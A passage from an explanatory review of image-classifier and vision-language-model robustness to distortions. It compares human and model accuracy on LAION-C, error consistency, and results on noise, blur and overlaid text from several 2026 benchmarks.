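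To check that the distorted pictures kept enough information for classification, Li and colleagues further trained ViT-H, a large transformer that had already learned from two billion LAION pictures, on more than 336,000 pictures with the six distortions. Its accuracy rose from 51.2 to 93.6 per cent on vertical lines, from 45.2 to 80.6 on mosaics and from 24.6 to 67.4 on stickers, and barely changed on undistorted photographs. The distorted pictures therefore contained useful evidence that the network could not use before this training. The researchers suspect that the retrained network relies on features that people do not use, and they ask others not to train on LAION-C except for analysis.

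### People and models on LAION-C

Nineteen students classified LAION-C pictures in a darkened cabin. They saw each picture for 2.5 seconds, then had 2 seconds to click on one of 16 icons. Each student answered 600 pictures in ten blocks and could earn a bonus for high accuracy. The practice pictures used other distortions, so the students got no practice with the ones in the test.

The researchers tested 58 vision models. They also tested GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro, two general-purpose models from 2024 that accept pictures and text, on a subset of 48,000 pictures. The table gives accuracy in per cent, averaged over the five levels. Guessing would score 6.25 per cent. EVA02-L and EVA-G are transformers that first learned to predict hidden parts of pictures and were then trained further on ImageNet.

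| Distortion | Average person | Best person | EVA02-L | EVA-G | ViT-H | GPT-4o | ResNet-50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mosaic | 50.8 | 58.0 | 53.6 | 48.8 | 45.2 | 42.8 | 28.0 |
| Vertical lines | 43.6 | 55.3 | 58.2 | 53.6 | 51.2 | 45.4 | 18.8 |
| Glitched | 71.0 | 78.7 | 78.2 | 70.8 | 69.8 | 65.1 | 20.8 |
| Luminance checkerboard | 53.1 | 63.4 | 93.6 | 97.2 | 88.2 | 80.1 | 23.4 |
| Geometric shapes | 34.3 | 40.4 | 76.4 | 81.0 | 64.4 | 54.2 | 21.2 |
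| Stickers | 29.1 | 35.7 | 40.6 | 53.4 | 24.6 | 36.5 | 7.0 |
| Average | 47.0 | 55.2 | 66.8 | 67.5 | 57.3 | 54.1 | 19.9 |

EVA02-L did better than the average person on all six distortions. In the 2018 comparison, people clearly outperformed networks under blur and noise, even though they saw each picture for only a fifth of a second. The students tested on LAION-C had much longer, so rushed viewing is unlikely to explain the models' lead.

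The best models and the best person scored similarly on mosaics, vertical lines and glitches. Each student apparently saw 300 pictures of a distortion, which gives a standard error of up to 3 percentage points, so EVA02-L's 2.9-point lead on vertical lines could be due to chance. People beat every model on the strongest vertical lines. The best models scored much higher on the other three distortions.

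Li and colleagues suggest that learning to predict hidden parts of images had prepared the models for covered pictures. The results for BEiT-v2, which also learned this way, only partly support this. Its larger version scored 43.8 per cent on stickers, well above ViT-H, but 11.8 per cent on shapes, not far above guessing. Models may also recognise the scene instead of the object. When stickers hide more than 90 per cent of a boat, a model could still answer "boat" from a little visible water, and the answer would count as correct.

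The researchers suggest that processing patches separately helps transformers on the checkerboard. The grid's cells match the patches of transformers that divide a 224-pixel picture into 16-pixel squares, much as the black squares did in Jain and colleagues' tests. But this match can't explain the best scores, because ViT-L, the most accurate model on the checkerboard at 98.6 per cent, uses 14-pixel patches.

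### Different mistakes at similar accuracy

Two observers can have the same accuracy and fail on different pictures. Li and colleagues therefore measured error consistency, which counts how often a model and a person are both right or both wrong. It corrects for chance with the same kappa (κ) formula that Kim and colleagues applied to people's answers. If the two accuracies are a and b, then

expected agreement = ab + (1 − a)(1 − b)

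Suppose a model is right on 80 per cent of pictures and a person on 70 per cent. If their mistakes are unrelated, they agree, meaning both are right or both are wrong, on 56 + 6 = 62 per cent of pictures. If they actually agree on 70 per cent, κ is 0.08 / 0.38 = 0.21.

The measured values were low, from 0 to 0.4 in the paper's main text and from 0.15 to 0.45 in the caption to the graph. Either range matches earlier results for older models, which suggests that models have become more accurate without making more human-like mistakes. However, only one student saw each picture, so the experiment doesn't show how closely two people would agree, and it is hard to say how far the models are from human consistency. The measure also doesn't account for which wrong class an observer chose.

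GPT-4o's explanations suggest that some of its mistakes came from the added pictures. It labelled a mosaic of a fruit "butterfly" and explained that many of the small pictures seemed to show butterflies. When it misclassified sticker pictures, it usually described the stickers and not the scene behind them. These explanations may not reflect what caused its answers, but they fit a pattern seen with constant fill, where classifiers treat the added material as evidence.

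### Noise and blur in newer classifiers

LAION-C does not show how newer models handle the three simple edits. *SwordBench* tested CLIP on ImageNet-C's corruptions. The researchers kept a CLIP transformer fixed, trained a small classifier for ten classes, including tractor, goldfish and pizza, and tested it on 500 photographs.

Of the 19 corruptions, only Gaussian noise and shot noise consistently lowered accuracy across the networks in the study. The drop was visible from severity 3 for Gaussian noise, where the standard deviation is 46 grey levels, and from severity 4 for shot noise. The largest drop came at severity 5. The ten classes look very different from one another, so an image can lose a lot of detail before a classifier mislabels it. With 1,000 classes, accuracy would probably start to fall at lower severities.

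*SwordBench* also found that overlaid text can mislead models that learn from captions without affecting another large model. Transparent text reading "husky" over photographs of cats lowered accuracy by 42 percentage points for CLIP and 16 for SigLIP, but not at all for DINOv2, which learns from pictures alone. The researchers had deliberately trained the classifiers on watermarked pictures and reported the most damaging combinations, so the figures do not measure how often text misleads these models in practice.

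*Probing Transformer Representations Layer by Layer, Module by Module* (2026) reports the accuracy of simple classifiers trained on the internal responses of a vision transformer with 307 million weights. They scored 90.2 per cent on pictures with altered contrast, 79.5 per cent under motion blur and 74.5 per cent under speckle noise, which is strongest in bright areas. Using responses from another part of the final layer raised accuracy only to 80.8 per cent under blur and 74.8 per cent under noise. Blur and noise remained harder than altered contrast, although this depends on how strong each edit is.

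### Questions about damaged pictures

A vision-language model takes a picture and text and answers in words. Its accuracy on questions isn't comparable with a classifier's. In a blurred photograph, a model may still recognize a bus but be unable to read the number on the front. The wording of a question can also give away the answer.

Two studies separate the effects of picture and text by damaging each independently. *Self-Captioning Multimodal Interaction Tuning* (2026) adds Gaussian, shot or impulse noise to the picture at five severities while leaving the question unchanged, then damages the question and leaves the picture unchanged. *Vision-Language Models Integrate Conflicting Evidence Like Biased Bayesian Observers* (2026) combines six levels of Gaussian blur, up to σ = 32, with six levels of random word replacement, which can show whether a model relies more on the text as the picture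 becomes less clear.

*VLM-RobustBench* (2026) ranks corruptions by how much they reduce performance. The table gives the most damaging corruption for each model at three severities, with the drop in points.

| Model | Low severity | Middle severity | High severity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma3-12B | Glass blur, 8.9 | Upsampling, 9.6 | Upsampling and zoom blur, 9.9 |
| InternVL3.5-8B | Glass blur, 5.6 | Zoom blur, 11.7 | Zoom blur, 12.3 |
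| Qwen3-VL-4B | Glass blur, 2.8 | Upsampling, 5.2 | Elastic distortion, 7.4 |
| Qwen3-VL-30B | Glass blur, 6.8 | Upsampling, 12.0 | Elastic distortion, 13.9 |

No type of noise was among the five worst corruptions for Gemma3-12B or InternVL3.5-8B at any severity, although noise stood out in the CLIP test. The difference could come from the models, the tasks or the strengths of the edits. Some of the five worst corruptions did cover part of the picture. Covering the centre lowered Gemma3-12B's score by 5.6 points at high severity, and covering random regions lowered InternVL3.5-8B's score by 4.9 points at middle severity.

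The larger Qwen model lost more accuracy than the smaller one at every severity, so adding weights didn't make it more stable, although a more accurate model also has more to lose. Higher severity didn't always do more harm. Glass blur lowered Gemma3-12B's accuracy by 8.9 points at low severity but only 4.6 at middle severity.

Training can reduce these losses. *Latent Denoising Improves Visual Alignment in Large Multimodal Models* (2026) tested two vision-language models on 11 benchmarks with noise, blur, weather and digital damage. Training with latent denoising improved results for all four types of damage at severity 5, and its advantage over standard training grew as the damage became more severe.

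Developers compress some models, or build them with few weights, so that they can run on phones and other small devices. Erol (2026), in *Edge Reliability Gap in Vision-Language Models*, compared a compressed Qwen2.5-VL-7B with the much smaller SmolVLM2-500M. Erol applied Gaussian blur with σ = 2 to 100 pictures that both models had handled correctly, for either a question or a caption. Both models' accuracy fell to 97 per cent, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 0 to 7 percentage points for each drop. An uncompressed Qwen model of the same size stayed at 97 per cent, and a smaller uncompressed one fell from 81 to 77 per cent.

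As in Jain and colleagues' tests, a small window made the blur milder than its σ suggests. The window was only 5 × 5 pixels, so the blur had about the same spread as a full Gaussian with σ = 1.3. If Erol blurred the photographs at their usual width of 640 pixels, this is equivalent to a σ of less than half a pixel in a 224-pixel picture. The scoring was also lenient, because a caption counted as correct if it shared one meaningful word with the reference. The small losses are therefore weak evidence that blur no longer matters to these models, and the differences between the losses could easily be due to chance.

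Confidence may be a poor indicator of errors in such models. On 2,000 questions about unedited photographs, the compressed Qwen model's confidence was above 0.9 for every answer and averaged 0.999, but only 55.6 per cent of its answers were correct.

### Familiar distortions or real generalisation

Better results on ImageNet-C could mean that larger models and training sets have removed much of the old weakness to distortions, or only that web data has made more distortions familiar.

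After training on two billion web pictures, ViT-H still scored only 19.4 per cent on the strongest vertical lines. Further training on LAION-C's distortions raised this to 90.0 per cent, which suggests that familiarity with a distortion matters. The 2018 networks similarly performed well on the noise they were trained on and failed on another type. Familiarity is not sufficient, however. CLIP's training data probably included grainy pictures, yet Gaussian noise still lowered its accuracy from severity 3 upwards.

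The comparison with people suggests that the models generalise. Web pictures are unlikely to contain many luminance checkerboards, yet several models far outperformed the best person on them. Li and colleagues conclude that the best models have become better at handling unexpected pictures, not only familiar ones. However, some of LAION-C's distortions may resemble edits used in training. For example, LAION-C covers pictures with stickers, which is similar to hiding parts of a picture during training. Mintun and colleagues found that this kind of similarity can explain much of a model's apparent robustness.

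ImageNet-C and LAION-C also rank models in largely the same order. Li and colleagues measured this agreement with Kendall's τ, the share of model pairs that both benchmarks rank in the same order minus the share they rank in opposite orders. For 40 models, τ was 0.66, which means that, if there were no ties, the benchmarks ranked about 83 per cent of pairs in the same order. ImageNet-C therefore still helps to predict performance on stranger distortions. This would be surprising if ImageNet-C scores reflected only familiarity with its distortions, although a generally better classifier should do well on both benchmarks.

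Training on web-scale data does not guarantee a good score on LAION-C. A ViT-B trained on the full ImageNet collection scored 47.1 per cent, while a ViT-B first trained on two billion LAION pictures scored 36.4 per cent. The LAION-trained model divides pictures into larger patches, which may explain part of the gap.

Comparing finished models can't show whether exposure to blurred and noisy pictures in training explains the high scores, because the models differ in too many other ways. A more direct test would be to train two copies of one model on web pictures, after removing blurred and noisy pictures from one copy's training set and an equal number of random pictures from the other's. If both copies did equally well on ImageNet-C's blur and noise, exposure to such pictures could not explain the high scores.
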